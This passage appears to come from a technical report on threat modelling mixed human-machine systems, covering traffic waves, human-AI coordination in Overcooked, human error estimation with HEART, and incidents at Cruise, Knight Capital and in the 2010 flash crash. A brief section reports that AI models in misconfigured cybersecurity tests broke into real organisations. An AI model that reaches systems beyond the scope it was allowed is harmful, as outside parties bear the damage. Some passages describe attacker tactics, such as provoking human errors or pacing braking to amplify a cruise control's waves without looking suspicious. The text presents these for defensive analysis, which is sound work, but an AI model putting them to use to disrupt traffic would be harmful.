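At ten steps this multiplies a consistent error by 55 and a random one by about 7. Predictions that are always slightly too timid therefore cause more trouble than predictions that are erratic but right on average. Wang and colleagues also find that, in their bound, planning further ahead helps the car up to a point and then hurts it. These results are theoretical, but they give a reason to check a human model for bias before checking it for scatter.

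### A worst-case bound

The remaining approach needs no prediction. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define a set of strategies $\sigma$, one per player, as $t$-immune if no other player loses when up to $t$ players act arbitrarily. Formally, for every set $T$ of at most $t$ players, every way $\tau_T$ in which they might act, and every player $i$ outside $T$,

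$$u_i(\sigma_{-T},\tau_T)\ \ge\ u_i(\sigma)$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $\sigma_{-T}$ means that everybody else sticks to their strategy. It makes no difference whether the players in $T$ are malicious, drunk or new to the game.

Halpern illustrates the need for the definition with a bargaining game. Any number of people sit at a table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or in a group, so "everyone stays" is stable by the usual standards of game theory. But "everyone stays" isn't even 1-immune, because if one erratic player leaves, everybody else drops from 2 to 0. "Everyone leaves" is immune to any number of erratic players, because a leaver gets 1 whatever the others do, but that is half of what each player would get if all stayed.

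Whether giving up the guarantee is worthwhile depends on how often people leave by mistake. With 22 people at the table, if each of the other 21 leaves by mistake with probability $p$, staying has an average payoff of $2(1-p)^{21}$, which beats a guaranteed 1 as long as $p$ is below about 3.2%. Even a rough prediction about people can therefore justify giving up a guarantee.

On the ring, no strategy makes steady traffic 1-immune, since one driver who parks will stop everyone. The learned car can still be guaranteed not to run into the car ahead. Suppose it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² (assumed figures). At 3.5 m/s, even if the car ahead stopped dead, it would need only $0.2\times3.5+3.5^2/16$, or about 1.5 metres, and it has 5.5 metres. This holds whatever the driver ahead does, short of reversing. At a motorway speed of 30 m/s, the same guarantee needs 62 metres, and other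 drivers would keep moving into a gap of that size. It is sensible to use bounds for collisions where the required gap is practical, and predictions for delay.

### How small differences become stop-and-go waves

Predicting one driver well is still not enough to predict 20 in a row. Suppose a driver on the ring glances at the scenery and eases off for a second. The driver behind notices late, after the gap has shrunk, and brakes slightly harder. The next driver also reacts late, to a larger slowdown, and several cars further back somebody stops. Cars leave the front of the jam one at a time while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards round the ring.

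The IDM shows when this happens. Let $f_s$, $f_v$ and $f_l$ be the change in a driver's acceleration per unit change in the gap, the driver's own speed and the leader's speed. By a standard result for a line of identical cars, slow disturbances grow from one car to the next if

$$f_v^2 < f_l^2+2f_s$$

Disturbances tend to grow when drivers respond strongly to the gap and weakly to speeds. At 3.5 m/s and a gap of 5.5 metres, the parameters used above give $f_s\approx0.36$, $f_v\approx-0.88$ and $f_l\approx0.52$. The left side is 0.78 and the right side is 1.00, so disturbances grow. A 20-second cycle of slowing and speeding up gets about 4% larger at each car and more than doubles after 21 cars.

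*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review, attributes these waves to differences in how people drive. Those differences seem to explain how the waves start, but they need only supply the first small disturbance, since the waves grow in the calculation even though the cars are identical and no driver makes a mistake. In simulations on a circular road, Treiber and colleagues also found a range of densities in which small disturbances die out and large ones grow. A touch of the brakes that does nothing on a quiet road may start a jam on a busier one.

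Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with people in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. They had university employees drive 21 or 22 cars around a 260-metre circular track, and asked them to drive as in rush hour and close any gaps. Waves appeared in every run. The researchers then tried to smooth the waves by having one car drive close to the average speed. The reported percentages compare the first period with waves against the best period under control, which somewhat overstates the controllers' effect.

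| Who smoothed the traffic | Cars | First wave | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated controller, target speed set from outside | 21 | 79 s | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained human driver, target speed set from outside | 21 | 55 s | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Automated controller, target speed estimated by the car | 22 | 161 s | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

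In the first run, a target of 7.5 m/s cut hard braking from 8.58 events per vehicle-kilometre to 0.12. When the researchers raised the target to 8 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic was going, the wave came back and hard braking rose to 2.50. Misjudging the pace of 20 drivers by half a metre per second was enough to undo much of the benefit.

The track also provides a rough check on the formula. With cars 5 metres long, the IDM parameters used above would give a steady speed of about 5.4 m/s for 21 cars on 260 metres. The measured throughput implies that drivers in the first run averaged about 6.3 m/s, even while the wave was going round. They had been told to close gaps, which explains part of the difference, but the formula again seems to predict more cautious driving than people showed.

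Since ordinary driving is enough to stop the traffic, a jam on the ring is very weak evidence of an attack.

### Machines trained without people: Overcooked

The learned car trained among copies of a formula. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment on what happens when such a machine meets people. The experiment used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both score 20 points. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks have to keep out of each other's way.

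They chose a cooperative game because training an agent against copies of itself, called self-play, had already produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. In a competitive game, an opponent who plays worse than expected only helps the agent. In one of their small examples, the agent expects a reward of 3 and gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In a cooperative example, the person's mistake hurts the agent, which expects 8 and gets 1.

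The experiment went as follows.

1. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens.
2. They split the recordings in two and trained a behaviour-cloning model on each half, one to train agents with and one to test them against.
3. They trained some agents by self-play, some in a population of other agents, and some with the first human model as their partner.
4. They paired every agent with the second human model, and then with real people.

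With the simulated person, the agents trained only with other agents did far worse than with their own kind, and the agent trained with the human model did much better than they did. Carroll and colleagues also tested the agents with 60 people recruited online. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent, for 400 time steps per kitchen. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, the type of agent significantly affected the score ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<0.01$), and the human-model agent outscored the agents trained by self-play ($p=0.01$) and population training ($p<0.01$).

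In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without examples of human behaviour usually expected everyone to circulate in one direction. When a person went the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave in. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for a soup from it while its partner filled the bottom one.

A human model could also make a planner perform worse. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program the first human model, then paired the program with the second, which came from different recordings of the same game. The planner got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse than with no human model. It seems to have failed because it was confident in slightly wrong predictions, since the same kind of planner did well with the correct model.

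### Cooperating with unfamiliar people

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the human model might have helped only because it was varied, in which case any sufficiently varied training would do. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many different kitchens to find out.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that Jha and colleagues (2025) used self-play across many generated kitchens to train agents that worked fairly well with people. Zhang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners, using simulated partners saved early, midway and late in training so that some were clumsy. They also trained the agent to predict what would happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a test, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent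 had never trained on those kitchens or on human recordings, but it scored significantly higher than the other five and players rated it the most adaptable.

Variety in both places and partners appears to matter. In a simpler foraging game, an agent trained in many places but only with itself scored about half as much as the new agent when the place and the partner were both unfamiliar. Agents trained in a single place failed in new ones, whether or not they had practised with a range of partners.

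In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with a varied set of imperfect artificial partners and then played with 40 people. They coordinated well, but generally scored lower with people than with other agents because the people's experience of the game varied.

The 2019 lesson therefore needs some revision, because in this game a wide enough range of artificial partners can replace human recordings. That is encouraging for anyone who has to test a machine before the public encounters it, but it is unclear how far the result applies to roads. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that study cooperation with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, where a collision delays players by only a second or two and everyone shares the same goal. They also found that the movements of better players were easier to predict, which suggests that such agents understand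 novices least.

### People change once they recognise a machine

All these human models treat people as fixed, but people learn too. Carroll and colleagues saw players learn within a single game which route an agent stuck to, and move out of its way. They think this partly explains why the self-play agents did less badly with real people than with the simulated person. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people paired with an agent in Overcooked tended to deliver the dishes themselves and leave the onions to the agent. The team's score stayed the same, so the change would not have been visible from scores alone.

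The best-known argument that people will take advantage of cautious machines is about crosswalks. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. Pedestrians wait even when they have priority, because the driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian values saving the wait at 1 and being hit at −10,000. Stepping out then makes sense only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about one in 10,000. If everyone knows that a car will always stop, that chance is close to zero, so everyone steps out and the car hardly moves. Cities could respond with fences or stricter enforcement.

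The argument assumes that people can recognise an automated car and that they trust it. Field evidence is mixed. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver in a car-seat costume and observed how 67 people responded to the apparently empty car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians mostly behaved as usual, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. This is evidence that people don't immediately exploit such cars, but most of those observed were encountering one for the first time.

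Drivers have shown more of the effect. In a controlled field test, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) found that drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed to be automated, and cut in more closely after overtaking it (*Behavioral Adaptations of Human Drivers Interacting with Automated Vehicles*). Favourable information about the car's behaviour encouraged this. In *Field Experiments on Longitudinal Characteristics of Human Driver Behavior Following an Autonomous Vehicle* (2020), Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that some drivers followed a recognisable automated car more closely, some hung back, and others drove as usual. An average might therefore show no change. These were short trials, whereas Millard-Ball's argument is about what people do after they have had time to learn.

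Simulations can include adaptation, but only as another guess about how people behave. Psarou and colleagues simulated 22 commuters choosing between two routes, some of them in automated cars that were still learning. When they gave the human drivers a 10% chance of switching routes, the traffic could easily slip from the better of its two stable patterns into the worse one. Stern and colleagues kept adaptation out by telling their drivers not to guess when the automated car was driving itself. That made it easier to isolate the car's effect on the waves, but the results don't show what 20 drivers would do on the second day, once they had noticed that one car always leaves a gap.

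### What a wrong human model costs in security

A simulation only reaches the states that its simulated people produce. The learned car on the ring uses the controller from Wu and colleagues, which trained among IDM drivers. Poudel and colleagues reproduced that controller and subjected it to 30 minutes of accelerations modelled on real driving. It had the most uneven speeds of the learned controllers they compared, with a standard deviation of 1.35 m/s. They were promoting their own controllers, so this result is only a reason to repeat the test. But if ordinary impatience can take a controller outside its training conditions, an attacker won't need unusual manoeuvres to do the same.

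The opposite problem is false alarms. Suppose the organisers of the ring treat any acceleration above 0.5 m/s² as suspicious because their simulated drivers rarely exceed it. Real drivers often do, and they also differ in temperament. The organisers would spend their time investigating people who merely drive briskly, and would probably start ignoring the alarms before a real attack came.

A designer who distrusts a machine's predictions can make it more cautious, but other people can exploit that caution. If a car controlled by a learning agent always brakes when somebody moves towards it, a driver in a hurry can cut in front of it every time on a multi-lane road. Most drivers who do this will mean it no harm, but someone could also plan to exploit the same weakness deliberately.

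A very broad human model, which includes timid, aggressive, clumsy and distracted drivers, is good for testing. It works much less well for deciding who is an attacker, because an attacker who drives like one of these drivers will also fit the model.

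## Estimating accidental disruption by human error

The human models used for the ring road leave out most accidents, so analysts have to estimate separately how often people make errors such as forgetting an instruction or missing a brake light. The best way is to count these errors in records of the same job. Where no records exist, analysts use human reliability analysis, a group of methods from industrial safety. The estimate belongs in a threat model as well as a safety case because an attacker can exploit an accident that somebody else caused.

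### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual classification comes from the psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990).

- A slip is a sound plan badly carried out. A driver means to brake and presses the accelerator.
- A lapse is a step that somebody forgets, such as switching off cruise control before a session in which everyone has agreed to drive by hand.
- A mistake is a faulty plan that somebody carries out correctly. A driver sees brake lights three cars ahead, concludes that there has been a crash, and stops.
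- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any wish to do harm. A driver reads a text message because nothing has happened for ten laps.

The type of error matters because the remedies differ. A checklist catches lapses but won't correct a driver who wrongly believes he is right. Training reduces mistakes, but experts still make slips because practice makes actions automatic. Violations respond to incentives, so an analyst can partly predict them from what people gain by breaking the rule. They are also the hardest type to tell from an attack, because both are deliberate.

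### The HEART formula

A widely used method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s for industries such as nuclear power. The analyst picks the closest of nine general types of task, each with a base error rate $P_0$, and then the conditions that make errors more likely, from a list of 38. Each condition $i$ has an effect $E_i$, the most by which it multiplies the error rate. The analyst judges what share $S_i$ of that effect applies, from 0 to 1. The estimate is

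$$P = P_0\prod_i\big[(E_i-1)\,S_i+1\big]$$

The condition multiplies the rate by 1 when the share is 0 and has its full effect when the share is 1.

Suppose that the organisers of the ring ask the 20 drivers to switch off their own cruise control before each session. This is a routine, well-practised task that takes little skill, for which HEART gives a base rate of 0.02. Nobody looks at the dashboards afterwards, and a lack of independent checking has an effect of 3. An organiser does remind everybody over a loudspeaker, so the analyst sets the share at 0.5:

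$$P = 0.02\times\big[(3-1)\times0.5+1\big]=0.04$$

The organisers care more about whether anybody forgets. If drivers forget independently, the chance of at least one error in $n$ exposures is

$$1-(1-P)^n$$

At a 4% error rate per driver, the organisers have a 56% chance of wrongly recording at least one car as hand-driven in a session with 20 drivers. Over five such sessions, the chance rises to 98%.

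Treating drivers' errors as independent is a strong assumption, since many drivers may forget at once if the loudspeaker fails. In the extreme case, where either everyone forgets or no one does, the chance of any error in a session falls from 56% to 4%, but when an error does happen, all 20 cars are on cruise control. An average of 0.8 drivers forget per session in both cases. Analysts should focus on independent errors if they are concerned about a single stray car, and look for common causes if they are concerned about the whole ring changing its behaviour.

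### How accurate the estimates are

Kirwan, Kennedy and colleagues (1997) tested HEART and two similar methods in *The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques*. Thirty practitioners, ten for each method, estimated the error rates of 30 tasks whose real rates the researchers knew. Overall, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate. The estimates of 23 practitioners correlated significantly with the real rates, so most of them could tell error-prone tasks from safer ones. But practitioners using HEART often chose different task types and conditions to describe the same task.

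A factor of ten is a wide margin once there are many exposures:

| Chance that one driver forgets | At least one of 20, in one session | At least one in five sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (a tenth of the estimate) | 8% | 33% |
| 0.04 (the estimate) | 56% | 98% |
| 0.4 (ten times the estimate) | almost 100% | almost 100% |

More than a quarter of the estimates in the trial were off by more than this. HEART is therefore better for deciding which error to deal with first than for establishing that an error will be rare.

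The trial used established industrial tasks, and there are reasons to expect worse results where people work with new machines. For example, no HEART task type describes approving a plan drafted by a software agent. The analyst could call it a simple task done with scant attention (error probability 0.09), a routine task (0.02), or a task that follows a procedure with some checking (0.003), so the choice of task type alone can change the estimate by a factor of 30.

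Novelty is also a listed condition and has the largest effect, 17. A share of 0.1 multiplies the error rate by 2.6, and a share of 1 multiplies it by 17. Nobody has good grounds for choosing between these shares when a machine has been on the road for a week. For a complex task with a base rate of 0.16, the full effect gives a "probability" of 2.7. Analysts cap such results at 1, but the need for a cap shows that they are using the formula outside the range where it works.

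A deeper difficulty is that HEART estimates how often people fail at a defined task, and a driver on a public road has no defined task towards a learned car. Following the car at a distance that suits human drivers isn't an error by ordinary standards, but the car may handle it badly. Whether an action disrupts the system depends on how the machine responds, and the three accidents described next show how much that can matter.

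### A pedestrian in the path of a driverless taxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles an hour. The driver of the other car fled.

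Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published the firm's analysis in January 2024. The taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian. The software was designed to move the taxi out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible if the car has only scraped a door. This is a fail-safe mode, the reduced behaviour a machine falls back on when it lacks information or detects a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

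The people involved did nothing very unusual. Pedestrians often cross against the signal, either deliberately or because they have not seen it, and drivers sometimes fail to stop for them. An analyst could have estimated both rates fairly well and still missed the dragging, which resulted from the way the machine responded. When Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, it estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

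### One server out of eight

Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In its 2013 order against the firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, set out how this happened:

1. A technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market, and missed the eighth. Knight's procedures did not require a second person to check.
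2. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on an older function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had never deleted it.
3. When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and switched the old function on. It kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customer's order, because Knight had moved the code that kept count in 2005 and had not retested the function.
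4. Staff tried to stop the losses by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. The old function then started on those as well.

Knight's system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, it had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Missing a server looks like a lapse. Removing the good code was a mistake, and a reasonable one for people who had installed new code a few days earlier and now saw the system fail. At the 4% rate from the ring, used here as an illustration, the chance of missing at least one of eight servers would be 28%. Knight could have used HEART to see that the installation needed a second check, but not to predict that one omission would cost $460 million, since that depended on dead code and on how fast the machine repeated its error.

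The second error, made during the repair, is more worrying for a threat model. People make repairs under time pressure and with little idea of what has gone wrong, and these conditions have some of the largest effects on the probability of error in HEART. An analyst who estimates the chance of a fault and then assumes a competent operator will fix it has probably left out the most likely error.

### A test connected to real organisations

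On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). People had misconfigured the tests, some of which dated back to April, so models meant to attack practice targets could reach real ones.

The human error here removed a boundary. A threat model for the tests would have listed the models, the practice targets and the staff, but not outside organisations, because the boundary was supposed to keep them separate. Leaving them out meant estimating the chance of such an error at zero. It is safer to write that assumption next to the list ("no outside party, provided the network settings are right") and have someone other than its author check it.

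### Scripted users in CAGE Challenge 4

Accidents show how errors do damage, but not how often. Researchers can repeat the same human errors thousands of times in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated computer network that learning agents defend against an attacker. TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, released it in 2024. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, reports that the challenge was designed to test whether teams of learning agents can protect an enterprise network.

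Five agents defend the network for 500 steps. The attacker starts on a contractor's network that nobody defends, so the defenders can never remove it completely. Every machine also has a scripted user, which at each step sleeps, works on its own machine or connects to a service elsewhere. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024) notes that an earlier round of the challenge described such users but left them out of the evaluation.

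The users err in two ways. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* documentation sets a 1% chance that any piece of work or connection triggers a false alert. Local work may also lead a user to open a phishing message, which gives the attacker a foothold. TTCP gives no figure for the phishing risk, calling it only "a small chance", and *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) likewise describes a "slight probability".

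These small rates add up quickly. In a sample step from CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, a tutorial for entrants, 29 of 48 users are active. If each has a 1% chance of causing a false alert, the chance of at least one in that step is $1-0.99^{29}$, or about 25%. If the users stayed that busy, there would be about 145 false alerts in 500 steps. Fourteen of the users are doing local work. If they opened a phishing message in one of every thousand local work actions, the attacker would get about seven openings per episode. At one in a hundred, it would get about 70.

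A false alert does harm only when a defender responds to it. Restoring a machine to a clean state takes five steps, during which its user cannot work. The defenders usually lose one point each time a user's local work fails, but they lose ten in the most critical zone while that zone's mission is under way.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examined how two publicly released defenders behave. One of them, KEEP, restored about 77 machines per episode against the standard attacker, but the attacker held only 45.6% of those machines just before the restoration finished. KEEP also ordered about 103 removals, a milder measure that kills suspicious processes, and 24.1% of these targeted a compromised machine. Choosing among the defended machines at random would have found a compromised one 18.9% of the time.

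In runs where a scripted supervisor assisted KEEP, Rice and colleagues also kept a list of the machines that had produced an alert since their last repair. On average, the list covered 38% of the defended machines, and the attacker held only 28.5% of those listed. The list also missed nearly half of the machines the attacker held. One cause of the wrong entries is false alerts from users, and another is that alerts stay on the list after the attacker has gone. The measurements do not separate the two, so they cannot be used to estimate the effect of users' errors alone.

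The amount of disruption that follows user error appears to depend heavily on the defender. H-MARL Expert, the defender from *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, disrupted the network less than KEEP did, although it faced the same kind of attacker and equally careless users. Its repairs hit a compromised machine 75.4% of the time, against 33.3% for KEEP when restorations and removals are counted together, even though the counting rule was slightly more lenient to KEEP. H-MARL Expert also lost fewer points, about 136 per episode against 187. Most of that difference comes from a one-point penalty for each restoration, which Rice and colleagues found in the simulator's code but not in its published reward tables. The penalty for KEEP's roughly 42 unnecessary restorations accounts for more than a fifth of its losses.

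A human error also affected the study itself. The simulator discards any order sent to an agent still busy with an earlier one, and returns no error message. For the first month, the researchers' scripted supervisor sent orders without checking whether agents were free. In runs with a harsher attacker, only 60.5% of its orders to KEEP and 35.8% of those to H-MARL Expert took effect. Once the supervisor waited for agents to be free, it gained 172.7 more points per episode with KEEP, and three of the researchers' early conclusions weakened or no longer held. A human supervisor who clicked "restore" and saw no error message would presumably also believe it had worked. HEART lists poor feedback from the system as a condition with an effect of 4.

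The scripted users are still a crude substitute for people. They never tire, learn or report a suspicious email, and they are as likely to err during an attack as at any other time. The simulated attacker can exploit their errors but has no way to cause them, for example by making a phishing message more convincing.

### Waiting for an error or provoking one

If an error has probability $P$ at each opportunity, an attacker waits $1/P$ opportunities on average. At 4%, that is 25 opportunities, which is a minor obstacle if the attacker loses nothing by waiting. In the simulated network, defenders may clear every machine they are responsible for and still have to start again when the next user opens a malicious message.

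Waiting also helps the attacker avoid detection. Suppose the driver just ahead of the cruise-control car wants to make the learned car behind it stop. If he brakes hard on an empty stretch, the recording will show it. He can instead wait until somebody further ahead brakes late, then brake slightly harder than necessary as the slowdown reaches him. Because he is adding to a wave he did not start, he will look in the recording like a driver who reacted a little badly to the car in front.

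Some errors stay in place for a long time. Knight's eighth server held the wrong code for days before the old function ran. No sign exists that anyone took advantage, but an outsider who knew about the error could have prepared trades to profit from a firm about to buy and sell at any price. For such errors, the analyst needs to estimate both how often they occur and how long they are likely to go unnoticed.

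An attacker in a hurry can raise $P$ by creating the conditions that HEART lists for engineers to remove. Shortage of time, for example, has an effect of 11. Suppose a confederate at the ring shouts that the session is about to start, and the analyst assigns the shortage a share of 0.4. The multiplier is $(11-1)\times0.4+1=5$, so the chance that a driver forgets to switch off cruise control rises from 4% to 20%. The chance that at least one of the 20 forgets rises from 56% to 99%. In an office, a false deadline or a flood of requests to the support desk could have a similar effect, and an attacker can also persuade a person to make a particular error. The exact figures are unreliable because the multipliers describe working conditions, not deliberate pressure, but such pressure almost certainly makes errors more likely.

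People can make far too many errors to list, so it is more practical to start with the machine's harmful responses, such as pulling over with someone under the car or restoring a healthy server, and work backwards to the human actions that could trigger them. For each action, the analyst records a range for its rate, whether an outsider could observe it, and whether an outsider could make it more likely. An error that is rare but easy to provoke should rank well above where its natural rate alone would place it. Cruise's estimate of one serious collision in 10 million miles or more, for example, applies to a city where nobody is trying to cause one.

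## Accounting for machines that follow fixed rules

A fixed-rule agent always does the same thing in the same situation, so its harmful responses are the easiest to list. Designers and attackers can both predict it better than they can predict any other participant. A driver troubled by another driver's odd braking will eventually hang back or complain, but a cruise control with a weakness keeps it until the maker issues an update. Many of these machines also act faster than people can step in. A trading program may have sent thousands of orders by the time an operator notices that it is behaving strangely.

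To account for a machine that follows a fixed rule, the analyst first obtains the rule or infers it from the machine's behaviour. The analyst next finds where a small change in what the machine observes produces a larger change in what it does, and then looks for situations in which the rule conflicts with the instructions that people follow.

### Inferring the rule

Suppose the cruise-control car on the ring sets its acceleration by a simple rule:

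$$\dot v = k_1\,(s-s_0-Tv)+k_2\,(v_l-v)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_l$ is the speed of the car ahead and $s$ is the gap between them. The car's target gap is $s_0$ metres plus the distance it travels in $T$ seconds. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car corrects an error in the gap and a difference in speed. This example uses the invented values $k_1=0.2$, $k_2=0.3$, $T=1$ and $s_0=2$. At 3.5 m/s the target gap is 5.5 metres, which is the average gap on the ring.

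An analyst without the code can work out these numbers by observing the car. The gaps it keeps at two steady speeds give $s_0$ and $T$. If it is travelling at the same speed as the car ahead and the gap is a metre too long, it accelerates at 0.2 m/s², which gives $k_1$. If the gap is right and the car ahead is 1 m/s faster, it accelerates at 0.3 m/s², which gives $k_2$. Real measurements are noisy, so they would take many repetitions, but the driver just ahead, whatever his motive, could collect them in an afternoon.

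Inferring a machine's rules from its behavior covers only the conditions that somebody has tried. For instance, nobody could have discovered the dormant function in Knight Capital's trading software by watching its orders before the function started running. It is therefore worth asking the maker for the code, or at least for a list of modes and what triggers each one. For a cruise control, the list should include the speeds at which it switches itself off. An inferred rule is also unreliable if somebody has since tampered with the machine.

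### Amplification along a line of cars

Suppose the car ahead slows from 3.5 to 2.5 m/s and stays there. The cruise-control car slows too, but with a delay. When it reaches 2.5 m/s, the gap is shorter than the 4.5 metres that the rule requires at that speed, so the car keeps slowing to widen the gap. It reaches its lowest speed, 2.34 m/s, after about 6.5 seconds. The driver behind the cruise-control car therefore sees it slow by 1.16 m/s, which is more than the 1 m/s by which the car ahead slowed.

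For a car ahead that speeds up and slows down repeatedly, the amplification depends on the rhythm. If $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the length of the cycle in seconds, the car's speed swing is larger than that of the car ahead by a factor of

$$G(\omega)=\sqrt{\frac{k_1^2+k_2^2\,\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2+(k_1T+k_2)^2\,\omega^2}}$$

| Length of the cycle | After one such car | After three in a row |
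|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 19 seconds | 1.18 | 1.66 |
| 60 seconds | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The car damps quick changes in speed but enlarges any cycle longer than about 13 seconds, and it enlarges cycles of about 19 seconds the most. An attacker who knew the rule would therefore ease on and off the accelerator slowly, which would have more effect than frantic braking and would look like part of the traffic. At a similar rhythm, each driver in the earlier calculation with the Intelligent Driver Model enlarged the swing by about 4%, so this one car enlarges it roughly as much as four of those drivers. If three drivers in a row secretly switch on the same cruise control, they enlarge the swing by two-thirds. These factors hold only for small swings, since no car can go slower than a standstill.

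The rule amplifies no rhythm at all if

$$k_1T^2+2k_2T\ \ge\ 2$$

With the values above, the left side is only 0.8. The maker could raise it to 2 by tripling $k_2$ to 0.9 or by doubling $T$ to two seconds. Tripling $k_2$ would make the car react sharply to every small change in the speed of the vehicle ahead, and doubling $T$ would require a gap of 9 metres at 3.5 m/s. Customers may dislike both changes, and neither benefits the person in the car much, because amplification mainly affects the traffic behind.

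### A learned controller behind a fixed rule

The learned car drives directly behind this cruise control. If its engineers retrained it there, it could come to depend on the cruise control's rule. Each time the car in front of the cruise control slows, the cruise control overshoots the slowdown by 16% and then partly recovers. The learned car's reward penalises acceleration, so training would favour following only about 86% of the cruise control's slowdown and waiting for the rest to disappear. That would work well until the maker fixed the overshoot, after which the learned car would slow down too little. Because it also observes the gap, it would probably correct itself before a collision, but the late correction would create a new disturbance for the drivers behind.

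The example is invented, but Carroll and colleagues saw a similar dependence in Overcooked, where agents trained with others like themselves relied on every partner circulating in one direction. Engineers can reduce this dependence by varying $k_1$, $k_2$ and $T$ during training. They should also retest the learned car after every update to the machines around it, so they need to be notified of those updates.

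### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Fixed rules amplified one another on a much larger scale on 6 May 2010, when the main American share indices fell 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The standard account is a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the report to 30 September 2010. The report's summary, which the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints, gives the following sequence of events in New York time.

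1. By 2:30 p.m., worries about European debt had already pushed prices down. Standing offers to buy E-Mini contracts, which are futures on an index of 500 large American companies, had fallen by 55% since the morning.
2. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time it took.
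3. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very fast and hold little for long, built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, and the selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The price fell by about 3%.
4. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. They traded over 27,000 and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell another 1.7%.
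5. At 2:45:28, the exchange's system automatically halted trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

The last drop before the halt happened too fast for anyone to intervene by hand. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate about the exchange's systems, put it at 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second.

The weak point in the selling rule was its input. The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, but other machines could raise the volume without any new buyer arriving. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands $c$ times within the next minute, counting the first sale, and that all other trading adds a constant volume $B$. The volume in minute $t$ is then

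$$V_t = B+0.09\,c\,V_{t-1}$$

If $c$ is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times $B$. If $c$ is above $1/0.09$, or about 11, volume grows and the program sells faster every minute, until it runs out of contracts or something stops it. The model is only an illustration, and the real $c$ is unknown. In the seconds before the halt, though, the high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings.

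A safety rule caused a second wave of trouble, which began at about 2:45 in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far, so that a person could check whether the data were wrong. This fail-safe is sensible for one firm, but when many firms paused at once, some shares had almost no buyers left, and orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids of a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

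### Competing accounts of the crash

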